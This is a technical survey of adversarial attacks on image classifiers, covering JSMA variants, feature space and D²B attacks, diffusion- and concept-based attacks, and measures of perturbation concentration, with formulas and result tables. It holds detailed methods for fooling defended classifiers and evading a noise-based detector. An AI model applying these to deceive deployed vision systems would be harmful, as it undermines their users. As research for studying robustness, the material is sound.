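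Smaller steps make the perturbation smaller but change more pixel values. Wiyatno and Xu reduced the step from 1 to 0.1 and limited the total change per value to 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the average number of values changed by maximal JSMA rose from 17.4 to 23.3, while the ℓ2 size of the perturbation fell from 2.16 to 0.54 and the success rate fell from 99.9% to 98.4%. Because the experiment changed the step and the limit together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from recomputing the gradients more often.

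FastJSMA may be more exposed to stale maps. Its running time rose only from 318 to 411 microseconds when the allowance went from two pixels to fifty, which suggests that it does not compute new gradients for every pixel it changes. Region attacks usually face a related problem, in that the network's evidence may move away from the chosen region as the attack progresses. Qian and colleagues locate the region from the network's evidence for the true class before they build the perturbation, and the CAMERAS objective includes no rule for updating $\Psi$. Dai and colleagues use no gradients. They measure the effect of each block on the current image, which is why their attack needs about 2,000 queries per picture.

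JSMA normally stops as soon as the label flips, which leaves the image just across the decision boundary, so it may not fool other networks. Combey and colleagues found this when they attacked a traffic-sign classifier through a substitute network. They therefore made the attack keep changing values up to the allowed number, even after the substitute's label had flipped. With 1% of the values changed, the non-targeted Taylor attack based on logits fooled the substitute on 78.6% of the signs and the target classifier on 48.2%. With 5% changed, those rates rose to 99.9% and 77.9%.

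## Changing strongly activated features inside the network

Attacks based on Grad-CAM use a network's internal activations to decide which pixels to change. Other attacks apply the limit inside the network. The pixels can take any valid value, while the attacker steers or restricts the activations they produce. The attacker controls only the image, so they have to find pixel values that lead to the desired activation, whereas a defender can mute an activation directly during training.

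Qiuling Xu and others at Purdue University developed two such methods. The feature space attack changes the style of a picture. The deep distribution bound attack (D²B) changes shapes and local patterns, mostly where the picture already has strong ones.

### The feature space attack

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, started from style transfer, the technique that redraws a photograph in the manner of a painting. Style transfer treats the mean and spread of the activations in each of a convolutional layer's grids, or channels, as style, and their arrangement of highs and lows as content. For channel $c$ of the activations $B$, with height $H$ and width $W$, these are

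$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} B_{hwc}, \qquad \sigma_c = \sqrt{\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}(B_{hwc}-\mu_c)^2}$$

The attack changes $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ and tries to leave the content alone.

It needs an encoder $f$, which turns a picture into activations, and a decoder $f^{-1}$, which turns activations back into a picture. The encoder consists of the first layers of VGG-19, a standard ImageNet network. To train the decoder, Xu and colleagues take two pictures $p$ and $q$ of the same class and give $p$'s activations the mean and spread of $q$'s:

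$$B^o_c = \sigma^q_c\,\frac{B^p_c - \mu^p_c}{\sigma^p_c} + \mu^q_c$$

The decoder is trained to generate a picture with the content of $p$ and the style of $q$. A content loss measures how far the new picture's activations are from $B^o$, and a style loss compares the means and spreads of its activations with those of $q$ at several layers. This training assumes that two pictures of one class differ only in style, which is doubtful for photographs. Two pictures of dogs can also differ in pose or the number of dogs, so the decoder may learn to treat some content as style.

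The attacker then looks for the permitted change $a$ to the activations that most increases the target classifier's loss:

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} L\big(f^{-1}(a(f(x))),\, y\big)$$

In the main version of the attack, two factors rescale each channel:

$$a(B)_{hwc} = e^{\tau^\sigma_c}(B_{hwc} - \mu_c) + e^{\tau^\mu_c}\mu_c, \qquad |\tau^\sigma_c|,\ |\tau^\mu_c| \le \varepsilon$$

Xu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to $\ln 1.5$ for untargeted attacks, so each mean and spread can shrink to two thirds of its value or grow by half. For targeted attacks they use $\ln 2$, so each can halve or double.

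For example, a hypothetical channel with activations 0, 0, 2 and 6 has a mean of 2. If the factors for the mean and the spread are both 1.5, the activations become 0, 0, 3 and 9. If only the spread grows by that factor, they become −1, −1, 2 and 8. A channel that is zero everywhere stays at zero under any factors, so the attack strengthens or weakens patterns that the encoder has already detected. The strongest activations often change the most. However, the attack can rescale all channels at once, not just the strongest, and each factor applies at every position, so the changes spread across the whole picture.

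In a second version, the attacker supplies a few example pictures and can use any weighted average of their means and spreads. Both versions performed about equally well.

The optimiser minimises the sum of an adversarial loss and the content loss. Using only the sign of the gradient, as PGD does, damaged the content too much, so Xu and colleagues capped the size of each gradient component and used Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) nevertheless solves the same problem with a conventional ℓ∞ attack on $\tau^\mu$ and $\tau^\sigma$, which shows that the method is a bounded attack in different variables. This follow-up also requires the image to cross a second classifier's decision boundary by a set margin, to avoid tailoring the image to a single network.

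### Accuracy and pixel distance under the feature space attack

Xu and colleagues tested networks that other researchers had adversarially trained. The "decoder only" column gives the accuracy on pictures that went through the encoder and decoder without an attack.

| Dataset and defence | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Decoder only | Under feature space attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 77.84% | 41.43% | 77.35% | 7.05% |
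| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.97% | 54.02% | 84.01% | 8.64% |
| ImageNet, feature denoising | 51.25% | 12.50% | 54.00% | 1.25% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and feature denoising adds layers that smooth the activations. These defences covered only small pixel changes, but the feature space attack makes large ones.

On the ImageNet network, untargeted PGD changed images by an average ℓ2 distance of 9.2, compared with 54.9 for the feature space attack. But the decoder alone, without any attack, produced a distance of 44.7 and did not reduce accuracy. Much of the 54.9 is therefore reconstruction error, so the large pixel distance is weak evidence that the attack needed large changes.

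Xu and colleagues also report that the attack moves the activations about as far as PGD does, with an ℓ2 distance of 236 compared with 227. They measure this distance after subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its spread, which removes exactly what the attack changes. The comparison suggests that the attack disturbs content about as much as PGD does, but it doesn't measure how far the style moved.

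In the human study, 110 people saw pairs of images, each an original and its attacked version, for three seconds per pair. Ten people judged each pair. Across several attack strengths, they picked the attacked image as the realistic one 41.9% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. In direct comparisons, people preferred this attack's images by 67% to 33% over those of an attack that recolours and retextures objects. They preferred PGD's images to this attack's by 60% to 40%, although PGD fooled the defended network less often (58% versus 88%).

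The attack also evaded a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how the activations change. On CIFAR-10, this detector caught 99.61% of PGD examples but only 0.04% of feature space examples. On ImageNet, it flagged 25.3% of feature space examples, but also 19.2% of normal images.

### A separate limit for each neuron

*Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2022) introduced D²B, which changes the content that the earlier attack left unchanged. Like PGD, D²B follows gradients to change the pixels, but it limits how far each neuron may move, where a neuron is a single activation at one position in one channel. It sets no limit on the pixels beyond their valid range.

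Their first attempt gave every neuron the same percentage limit. Under a 10% limit, a neuron that ranges from 0 to 1,000 and is currently at 500 could move between 400 and 600. The resulting images were noisy. A one-unit change in activation can be large for one neuron and trivial for another, whereas a one-unit change in brightness means much the same at every pixel. The significance of a change also depends on the neuron's starting value. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a shift of 0.5 matters much more when the neuron is at 1 than when it is at 4, far out in the tail of its distribution.

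D²B therefore measures movement in quantiles. Let $C_i(y)$ be the share of training images on which neuron $i$ has an activation of at most $y$. If the original image gives the activation $y_i$, the attacked image must keep it within

$$\Big[\,C_i^{-1}\big(\max(C_i(y_i)-\varepsilon,\,0)\big),\ \ C_i^{-1}\big(\min(C_i(y_i)+\varepsilon,\,1)\big)\Big]$$

For a neuron whose activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gives these ranges.

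| Original activation | Lowest permitted | Highest permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 1.16 | top of the neuron's range |

An activation can change in either direction by roughly $\varepsilon$ divided by the density of the distribution at that point. The density is lower at unusual activations, so strongly activated neurons can change a lot, while those near their average can change very little. Unusually negative activations can also change more, but if the next operation is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, most of that change has no effect.

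This probably explains why the changes are concentrated where the image already has strong local features. *D2B* (Xu, Tao and Zhang, 2020), the preprint of the same work, describes a photograph of a barrow in which the attack changed detailed areas more than the snowy background. Changes in detailed areas are harder to notice because they blend into existing texture.

D²B comes close to an attack that targets highly activated features without limiting pixel changes. It targets these features only indirectly, through a looser limit on how much they can change, since its objective does not select them.

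### Where to put the limit and how to enforce it

Xu and colleagues call the set of neurons they limit a throttle plane. It contains all the outputs of one operation in the network, such as the sums just before a ReLU. Limits placed just after a ReLU work badly, because a neuron's value before the ReLU can fall from −0.1 to −10 while its output stays at zero. They therefore look for planes where the activations are approximately normally distributed. For a given mean and variance, a normal distribution has the highest entropy, which they take as a sign that the neuron carries more information.

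The plane must also cut every path from the input to the output. A ResNet block adds its input, carried by a shortcut, to the result of its main calculation. Limiting only the main calculation left the shortcut unrestricted, and the images looked unnatural. Limiting each branch separately also worked less well, because two permitted changes can add up to a forbidden one. Of the positions tested in the block, the sum of the two branches, just before the ReLU, gave the best images.

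The limits can come from a different network than the one under attack. The attacker feeds the same picture to this reference network and to the target network, which supplies the classification loss. A separate reference network worked best in practice, partly because the target may not have a suitable plane.

To enforce the limits, D²B adds a penalty for each neuron:

$$L_i = k\left[\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i^{adv}-y_i)}{high_i-y_i} + \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(y_i-y_i^{adv})}{y_i-low_i}\right]^b$$

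Here $y_i^{adv}$ is the activation for the attacked image, and $low_i$ and $high_i$ are the ends of the permitted range. The bracket gives the share of the available room that the neuron has used. With $k = 10^5$ and $b = 200$, the penalty is practically zero when the neuron has used half the room, about 3.5 at 95%, about 13,000 at 99% and over a billion at 105%. The usual logarithmic barrier becomes infinite at the limit and undefined beyond it, which causes numerical errors when an inactive neuron suddenly activates and overshoots the limit.

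Xu and colleagues compared the polynomial penalty with two alternatives on an adversarially trained ResNet-152. One clips any activation that leaves its range. The other, which Kumari and colleagues developed for adversarial training, first finds bounded internal activations that would make the network err, then searches for pixels that reproduce them. Activations depend strongly on one another, so there may be no image that produces the activations found in the first step. The penalty kept 97% of the images within the limits, while neither alternative kept any. The success rates were 25.8% for the penalty and 21.9% for each alternative.

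### D²B's success rates and human study

Xu and colleagues express D²B's limit relative to the basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without the random start. BIM4 allows each pixel to change by 4% of its full range, or about 10/255. D²B40 allows 40% of the average quantile change that BIM4 caused in each plane. These are the results on the adversarially trained ResNet-152, where an attack succeeded only if the true label dropped out of the top five predictions.

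| Attack | Success | Pixel ℓ2 | Pixel ℓ∞ | Largest quantile change, deepest plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM4 | 58% | 14.49 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| D²B10 | 61% | 6.65 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| D²B20 | 86% | 15.43 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| D²B40 | 97% | 21.84 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| D²B50 | 98% | 27.08 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

At similar success rates, D²B10's changes had less than half the ℓ2 size of BIM4's but nearly three times the ℓ∞ size. Xu and colleagues say D²B needs less perturbation, which is true in this comparison when size is measured in ℓ2. The stronger D²B settings had much higher success rates than BIM4, but their changes also had a larger ℓ2 size.

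As the last column shows, BIM4 moved at least one neuron across 89% of that neuron's distribution, even though it changed each pixel by at most 4% of its range. D²B40 let some pixels change by more than a fifth of their range, but moved no neuron in the plane by more than 35% of its distribution.

The human study had 252 participants and compared 3,700 attacked images with real ones, using 100 pairs for each of 37 attack settings. Three people saw each pair for five seconds and judged which image looked unreal. The preference rate is the share of answers in which people mistook the attacked image for the real one.

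Against the adversarially trained network, D²B40 had a preference rate of 36%. BIM2, with half of BIM4's pixel limit, had a similar rate but succeeded on only 37% of images. One setting of the feature space attack also had a similar rate and succeeded on 66%. The strongest setting of the recolouring and retexturing attack matched D²B40's success rate, but people took its images for real only 4% of the time.

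Xu and colleagues conclude that people cannot easily distinguish D²B's images from real ones. But a preference rate of 36% means people identified the attacked image in 64% of cases. If the 300 answers were independent, guessing would usually be right 44% to 56% of the time, so people could detect the changes, though not reliably. They judged only which image was fake, not whether it still showed its original class.

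### What moving the limit achieves

Xu and colleagues point out that a pixel attack is the special case of a feature space attack where the encoder and decoder leave their inputs unchanged. Moving the limit inside the network therefore replaces one measure of similarity with another. The benefit depends on whether the new measure matches human perception better and allows changes that existing defences don't cover.

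The second benefit is easier to demonstrate for D²B. On the ordinary ResNet-50, D²B40 was about as effective as the BIM attacks with small limits, and people took its images for real roughly four times in ten. D²B had a clear advantage on the adversarially trained network. BIM stayed within the kind of small pixel limit that such training covers, while D²B's largest pixel changes were several times bigger.

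It is less certain that limiting activations agrees better with human perception. D²B depends on the hypothesis that a small change in the reference network's activations is a small change in meaning. With VGG16 as the reference network, some images acquired a visible checkerboard pattern even though the neurons were subject to limits, so an activation limit, like a pixel limit, can permit changes that a person notices. Xu and colleagues suspected that the pattern appeared because the attack limits each neuron independently of its neighbours. They added a penalty that makes neighbouring neurons change by similar amounts, which removed most of the pattern and raised the preference rate by 6%. VGG16 gave more natural images than the adversarially trained ResNet-152, which allowed more effective attacks.

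### Diffusion-based attacks

Newer unrestricted attacks mostly use diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. To attack an existing photograph, the attacker runs these steps backwards to obtain a latent, a grid of numbers from which the model can redraw almost the same photograph. The attacker then searches for a slightly different latent from which the model draws a picture that the classifier gets wrong.

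Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, update the latent $z_T$ as follows:

$$z_T \leftarrow \Pi_{z_T^0+\varepsilon_a}\big(z_T + \mu\,\mathrm{sgn}(m)\big)$$

Here $z_T^0$ is the original latent, $\mu$ is the step size and $m$ is a running total of past gradients. This is almost the PGD formula, with a ball of size $\varepsilon_a$ around the latent instead of around the image. The attack is bounded in the latent but has no separate small limit on the pixels.

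Even slight noise in the latent can change what the picture shows, so a small ball does not guarantee a small visible change. Jiang and colleagues therefore first train a small set of extra weights so that the model reproduces the original picture even from a noisy latent, and then attack the classifier. If an attacker pursues both goals at once, the optimiser can raise the success rate by spoiling the picture. Their attack has no term that favours salient regions, and the changes can spread across the whole image because the latent covers all of it.

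Some diffusion attacks use a kind of saliency, though not always to choose what to attack. Fazlija and colleagues describe DiffAttack, which optimises the latent and uses the diffusion model's attention maps to preserve the picture's structure. Some of these maps record how strongly each part of the image relates to each word of a text description. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the target classifier's gradient to guide the denoising steps. When the result should resemble a particular photograph, the attack also mixes in that photograph's content, using a saliency map to carry over the important parts rather than to find the pixels to change, as JSMA does. Preserving the subject of a generated image was still a research problem in September 2026, when *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* addressed it.

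### Concept-based attacks

Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, dispense with a single original picture. Their attacker starts from a concept, such as one particular corgi, and generates a new picture of it with a different pose, viewpoint or background. They describe the attack as sampling from a product of two probability distributions:

$$p_{adv}(x) \propto p_{vic}(x \mid y_{tar}) \cdot p_{dis}(x \mid \mathcal{C})$$

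The first factor is high for pictures that the classifier assigns to the target class $y_{tar}$, and the second is high for pictures that look like the concept $\mathcal{C}$. An ordinary attack fits the same formula if the second factor is centred on one image. If that factor is a normal distribution, for example, it penalises the squared ℓ2 distance from the image. Widening the second factor to cover a whole concept lets more pictures score high on both.

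Zhang and colleagues tested 26 objects, including animals, toys and household items. They had only five or six photographs of each, so they used an image generator to make 30 more. They fine-tuned a diffusion model on the enlarged set and tried to turn every object into each of 30 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, which gave 780 attempts per method, with ten candidates generated for each attempt. When candidates tied, they chose the picture with the lowest probability for the target class under the "conservative" rule and the one with the highest under the "aggressive" rule.

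| Attack | Fooled ResNet-50 | Target in ResNet-152's top five | Similarity score from users |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCF (recolouring) | 1.15% | 1.41% | 0.19 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 6.03% | 1.92% | 0.28 |
| DiffAttack (diffusion) | 84.23% | 8.33% | 0.76 |
| ProbAttack (diffusion, one image) | 59.23% | 3.33% | 0.80 |
| Concept-based, conservative | 97.82% | 2.82% | 0.97 |
| Concept-based, aggressive | 97.82% | 8.72% | 0.88 |

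The most informative comparison is with ProbAttack, which is the same method with a single original image. Using a concept instead of one image raised the success rate from 59% to 98%. But the adversarial images, which were made using ResNet-50's gradients, rarely transferred to other networks. Even under the lenient top-five criterion, the aggressive version succeeded only 8.72% of the time on ResNet-152 and at most 11.54% on any of the other networks tested.

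People rated the images from the recolouring attack as the least similar, but these images had a higher average similarity score (0.87) from CLIP, a network that compares the content of images, than those from either concept-based version (0.83 and 0.80).

A concept-based attack can alter the whole image and does not target a salient region or activation, so its errors are harder to interpret. When the pose, viewpoint and background all change together, a wrong label could be due to any of them, or to a fainter pattern that the generator added.

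## Measuring the size and shape of the distortion

JSMA pushes a few dozen values to the end of their range, D²B changes some pixels a lot and most only a little, and a diffusion attack can redraw the whole image. A single norm cannot capture these differences, and two norms can rank the same pair of attacks in opposite orders.

Suppose one attacker adds 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 picture, and another changes 40 of the 3,072 values by 0.8 each.

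| Measure | All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 40 values by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (peak change) | 0.031 | 0.8 |
| ℓ2 | 1.74 | 5.06 |
| ℓ1 | 96.4 | 32 |
| Effective support | 3,072 | 40 |
| Share of the change in the largest 1% of values | 1% | 78% |

The 40-value change is about 25 times as large in ℓ∞ and three times as large in ℓ2, but only a third as large in ℓ1. The last two rows describe the shape of the change rather than its size.

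### Peak, concentration and perceptual distance

The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, but not how many values changed by that amount. It is 0.8 whether an attack changes one value by 0.8 or 40 values by 0.8 each.

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, add two measures of concentration. The top-mass share $M_q$ is the part of the total change that falls on the most-changed fraction $q$ of the values. Effective support is roughly the number of values that carry the change:

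$$M_q(\delta) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathrm{Top}_q(\delta)} |\delta_i|}{\|\delta\|_1}, \qquad S_{\mathrm{eff}}(\delta) = \frac{\|\delta\|_1^2}{\|\delta\|_2^2}$$

The top-mass share depends on the choice of $q$ and can reach its maximum for changes that affect different numbers of values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the top 5% is 154 values, so a change to 40 values and a change to 150 both score 100%.

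Effective support has no such cut-off, and faint noise affects it less than it affects a plain count of changed values. If the second attacker also changes the remaining 3,032 values by 0.001 each, the count jumps from 40 to 3,072, but effective support rises only to 48. However, effective support doesn't measure the size of the changes, because doubling every change leaves it the same. None of the measures in the table depends on location either, so 40 changed values scattered over the sky score the same as 40 on a dog's face.

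LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) and DISTS (Deep Image Structure and Texture Similarity) are learned distances between two images, meant to follow human perception more closely than pixel norms do. Lower values mean more similar images. Such measures can distinguish between attacks that have the same pixel limit. *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks* (Li and Chen, 2020) compares two attacks on a photograph of an Italian greyhound, both with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Both changed the label to "whippet", but the LPIPS distance was 0.204 for an existing attack and 0.078 for the paper's own attack, which includes perceptual distance in its objective.

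A low learned distance does not prove that people can't see the change, or that the picture still shows its original class, which is for human judges to decide. The distances also depend on the kind of picture, so comparisons make sense only within one dataset. In another experiment, described below, attacks with the same average change per value had LPIPS distances of about 0.002 on CIFAR-10 and 0.042 on ImageNet.

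### How the norm shapes the change

A perturbation's shape depends partly on the norm that limits it. Suppose the loss is linear in four input values, with slopes of 4, 2, 1 and 1. The best change under an ℓ∞ limit moves all four values by the same amount, because the limit applies to each value separately. The best change under an ℓ2 limit follows the gradient, so the values change in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 : 1. An ℓ1 limit applies to the total change across the values, so the best change moves only the first value. The effective supports of these three changes are 4, 2.9 and 1, respectively.

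An ℓ2 attack can therefore seem to target the important parts of an image even though its objective has no term for saliency. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, note that ℓ2 attacks "can appear to concentrate" on the salient parts of an image, while ℓ∞ attacks spread the change evenly. They made this remark in passing, about networks that predict brain activity, and did not measure the concentration. The remark fits the arithmetic above if the steepest slopes lie on the salient parts. The difference in shape mattered little for their purpose, since the sensitivities they measured under the two norms had a correlation of 0.97.

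### Capping each value inside an ℓ1 budget

An ℓ1 attack on an image classifier tends to make large changes to few values. Shirian and colleagues tested whether it has to. They kept the ℓ1 budget $B$ and added a cap $c$ on the change to each value:

$$\|\delta\|_1 \le B, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le c, \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^D$$

$D$ is the number of values in the picture. With $c = 1$ the cap has no effect, since a value can't move by more than its full range. They then tightened the cap in steps from 64/255 to 2/255.

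The experiments used three existing attacks. APGD-L1 is a version of PGD for ℓ1 budgets that adapts its step size. SLIDE uses only about 1% of the gradient components at each step, those largest in magnitude. FMN-L1 searches for the smallest successful change. Each attack was run on six networks with ordinary training, two each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, giving 18 combinations of attack and network. The main ℓ1 budget was 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet.

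For each combination, Shirian and colleagues looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success rate. The results for APGD-L1 were as follows.

| Network | Tightest cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Growth in effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16/255 | 96.0% | 92.7% | 2.5 times |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8/255 | 96.9% | 93.0% | 3.7 times |
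| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8/255 | 97.5% | 93.9% | 4.2 times |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2/255 | 97.4% | 98.3% | 11.3 times |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 8.4 times |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 7.5 times |

In all 18 combinations, a cap of 32/255 or tighter was enough to keep at least 95% of the attack's success, as the selection rule required. The median cap was 8/255. With these caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while the median peak fell by 80% and effective support nearly tripled. The tightness of the caps is more informative than the 97%, because the rule guarantees at least 95%. Keeping 99% of the success took a median cap of 32/255, so a small share of the successes seemed to depend on larger changes.

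In two rows of the table, the capped attack did better than the uncapped one. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped attack must have missed some solutions. On ViT-B/16, success rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. The attack at 4/255 kept 85% of that best success rate, compared with 106% of the uncapped rate.

More computation narrowed these gaps but did not close them. In a separate test on ResNet-50 with 700 ImageNet images, running APGD-L1 five times instead of once reduced the advantage of the 64/255 cap from 4 percentage points to 2. On CIFAR-10, stronger versions of APGD-L1 and FMN-L1 kept about 96% of their success at the caps chosen earlier.

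### Spending less or spreading more

A capped attack might have a lower peak only because it uses less of its budget. To check this, Shirian and colleagues measured the ℓ1 size of each successful capped change and ran the uncapped attack on the same picture with exactly that budget. For APGD-L1 on CIFAR-10, the cap lowered the median peak from 0.306 to 0.063 and raised effective support from 37 to 90. On ImageNet, it lowered the peak from 0.457 to 0.016 and raised effective support from 215 to 1,770. The capped attack therefore spread the same total change more widely. The cap also spread out SLIDE's changes, but less, perhaps because SLIDE follows so few slopes at each step.

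The capped changes were still sparse. An effective support of 90 is about 3% of the values in a CIFAR-10 picture, and 1,770 is about 1.2% of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph. The experiment shows that the attacks usually don't need very large changes to single values, but they may still need to choose which values to change.

The lower peaks came with smaller perceptual distances on ResNet-50. APGD-L1's median LPIPS fell from 0.0155 to 0.0049 and its DISTS from 0.0194 to 0.0074, while its success rate fell from 89.4% to 85.5%. LPIPS fell less for the other two attacks, by 26% and 38%. The distances also fell when Shirian and colleagues compared only pictures on which an attack had fooled the model both with and without the cap.

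Still, no measure of shape can replace the learned distances. Across all the successful attacks in this test, the peak correlated at 0.34 with LPIPS and 0.42 with DISTS, while effective support correlated at only 0.13 and 0.08. A higher top-1% share went with lower perceptual distances (−0.30 and −0.22), although the effect of the cap might suggest the opposite. This may be because the correlations pool three attacks that distribute their changes differently.

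### Why clipping afterwards fails

A simpler way to lower the peak is to run the ordinary attack and then clip any change that exceeds the cap. Shirian and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255. APGD-L1 fooled ResNet-18 on 46.7% of the pictures after clipping and on 92.2% when the cap applied throughout the attack. For FMN-L1, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. FMN-L1 looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, so clipping that change even slightly may move the picture back to the correct side.

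To enforce both limits during the attack, they project the proposed change $v$ onto the permitted set after every update:

$$z_i = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{sgn}(v_i)\,\max(|v_i| - \lambda,\, 0),\ low_i,\ high_i\big)$$

The limits $low_i$ and $high_i$ combine the cap with the valid pixel range. The number $\lambda$ is zero if the clipped change fits the ℓ1 budget $B$. Otherwise, a search finds the $\lambda$ that makes the total absolute change equal to $B$.

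Suppose an attacker proposes changes of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, with a total budget of 0.8 and a cap of 0.3 on each change. Without the cap, $\lambda$ is 0.3 and the projection gives 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. Clipping this afterwards leaves 0.3, 0.2, 0 and 0, a total of 0.5, so more than a third of the budget goes unused. With both limits in the projection, $\lambda$ is 0.05 and the result is 0.3, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which uses the full 0.8. As long as the attack is still running, the attacker can then compute new slopes for this changed picture and improve it further.

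For networks with ordinary training, then, much of the concentration comes from how the optimiser works and isn't necessary for the attack to succeed. Without a cap, the optimiser concentrates the changes where the slopes are steepest, but with one, it finds other values that work almost as well. A map of the pixels that a sparse attack changed therefore shows one way to fool the network, but it doesn't identify every pixel that the network relies on.

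### Adversarially trained networks

The results are less clear for adversarially trained networks. Shirian and colleagues tested four of them with APGD-L1 and SLIDE, and again looked for the smallest cap that kept 95% of the attacks' success.

| Network and the changes it was trained on | APGD-L1 | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 64/255 | 64/255 |
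| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | no cap sufficed | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | no cap sufficed | 4/255 |

On the two networks trained only on ℓ∞ changes, every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried reduced APGD-L1's success by more than 5%. A plausible reason is that this training covers small changes to many values, which leaves large changes to a few values as the easier way to fool the network. The results for SLIDE do not fit this explanation well, particularly the 4/255 cap on ImageNet. But SLIDE fooled that network on only 6.0% of the pictures (44 of 731), compared with 20.8% for APGD-L1. It may have missed the solutions that need large changes, in which case a tight cap would have little effect on its success.

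Because so few attacks succeeded, the chosen cap can depend on a few images. It also depends more on the threshold than it did for ordinary networks. The median cap was 32/255 for keeping 90% of the success and 64/255 for keeping 95%. Keeping 99% typically required removing the cap.

### What an ℓ1 budget leaves open

With the cap off, these attacks had no small limit on how much each value could change, but the total change was still limited to a small amount. A budget of 4 allows only five changes of 0.8. The 40-value change in the first table would total 32, and JSMA with an allowance of 112 values could reach a total of 112.

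There is a hint that the results might carry over to such totals, but it isn't obvious that they do. When Shirian and colleagues doubled the budget on the ordinary networks, the tightest sufficient cap became tighter in 10 of the 18 combinations and stayed the same in the other eight. Arithmetic also supports this. A total of 32 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture changes each value by only 2.7/255, well within the 8/255 that PGD commonly uses, so an attacker with that budget has little need for large jumps if the network is weak against small dense changes. The jumps may matter more if the network has been trained against such changes.

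An ℓ1 budget in pixel space may be the wrong starting point for attacks on internal features. In the feature space attack, for example, capping the pixel changes would limit the decoder's reconstruction error as well as the attack.

### Steering the change towards important pixels

Concentration measures how many values carry the change, not whether those values are important. *Don't Waste the Noise* (Shirian and Vadaei, 2026) adds a term to the attack that steers the change towards pixels with steep slopes. The attack limits the average change per value to 4/255 and gives each pixel its own cap, generally close to 12/255. The map of important pixels only influences how the attacker distributes the change. The attacker can still change any pixel, and no pixel gets a higher cap for being important.

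The attacker computes the slope of the true class's logit for each pixel of the clean picture, averages its absolute value over the three colours, and scales the resulting map $M$ so that its mean is 1. The attack then maximises the usual loss plus $\lambda$ times a reward, where $\lambda$ is now a weight:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i (M_i - 1)\,|\delta_i|}{D\,b}$$

Here $b$ is the permitted average change. In practice, the attack uses a smooth approximation of $|\delta_i|$ to avoid the kink at zero. The formula rewards changes to a pixel with $M = 3$ and penalizes changes to one with $M = 0.5$. Without the −1, it would reward changes to every pixel, and in tests that version did worse than an attack with no map.

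Shirian and Vadaei attacked ten adversarially trained networks. On every network, their attack had a higher success rate than the best of three comparison attacks, by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points. The comparison attacks put about 11% of their change on the most important 10% of the pixels, close to the 10% that an even spread would put there. Shirian and Vadaei's attack put 19% to 30% there, without increasing the average change.

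To test whether the pixels' importance was the reason, they replaced the map with other maps on one network per dataset. These are the success rates.

| Map | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 23.9% | 24.0% |
| Random | 14.2% | 28.2% | 29.2% |
| Inverted | 14.5% | 25.9% | 23.4% |
| Smoothed | 17.6% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| True | 19.6% | 37.9% | 36.8% |

A random map produced 31% to 43% of the full gain. On the two CIFAR networks, even favouring the *least* important pixels beat using no map. Some of the benefit therefore comes from distributing the budget unevenly, regardless of which pixels receive more. Comparing the true map only with no map would have made all of the benefit appear to come from saliency.

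Concentrating more of the change on important pixels did not always raise the success rate either. On CIFAR-10, success peaked at 20.6% with a weight of 0.35 and fell to 14.7% with a weight of 1, although the share of the change on important pixels kept rising. The map may also become outdated, because the attacker computes it once and never updates it.

The map-guided attack's gains are relative to attacks that spread their change almost evenly. An adapted version of APGD-L1, an attack designed for ℓ1 budgets, did much better under the same limits without using the map. It fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 32.6% of the pictures, compared with 18.0% for the map-guided attack, and an ImageNet network on 69.0%, compared with 36.0%. This is perhaps unsurprising, since an ℓ1 attack already concentrates its changes where the slope is steep.

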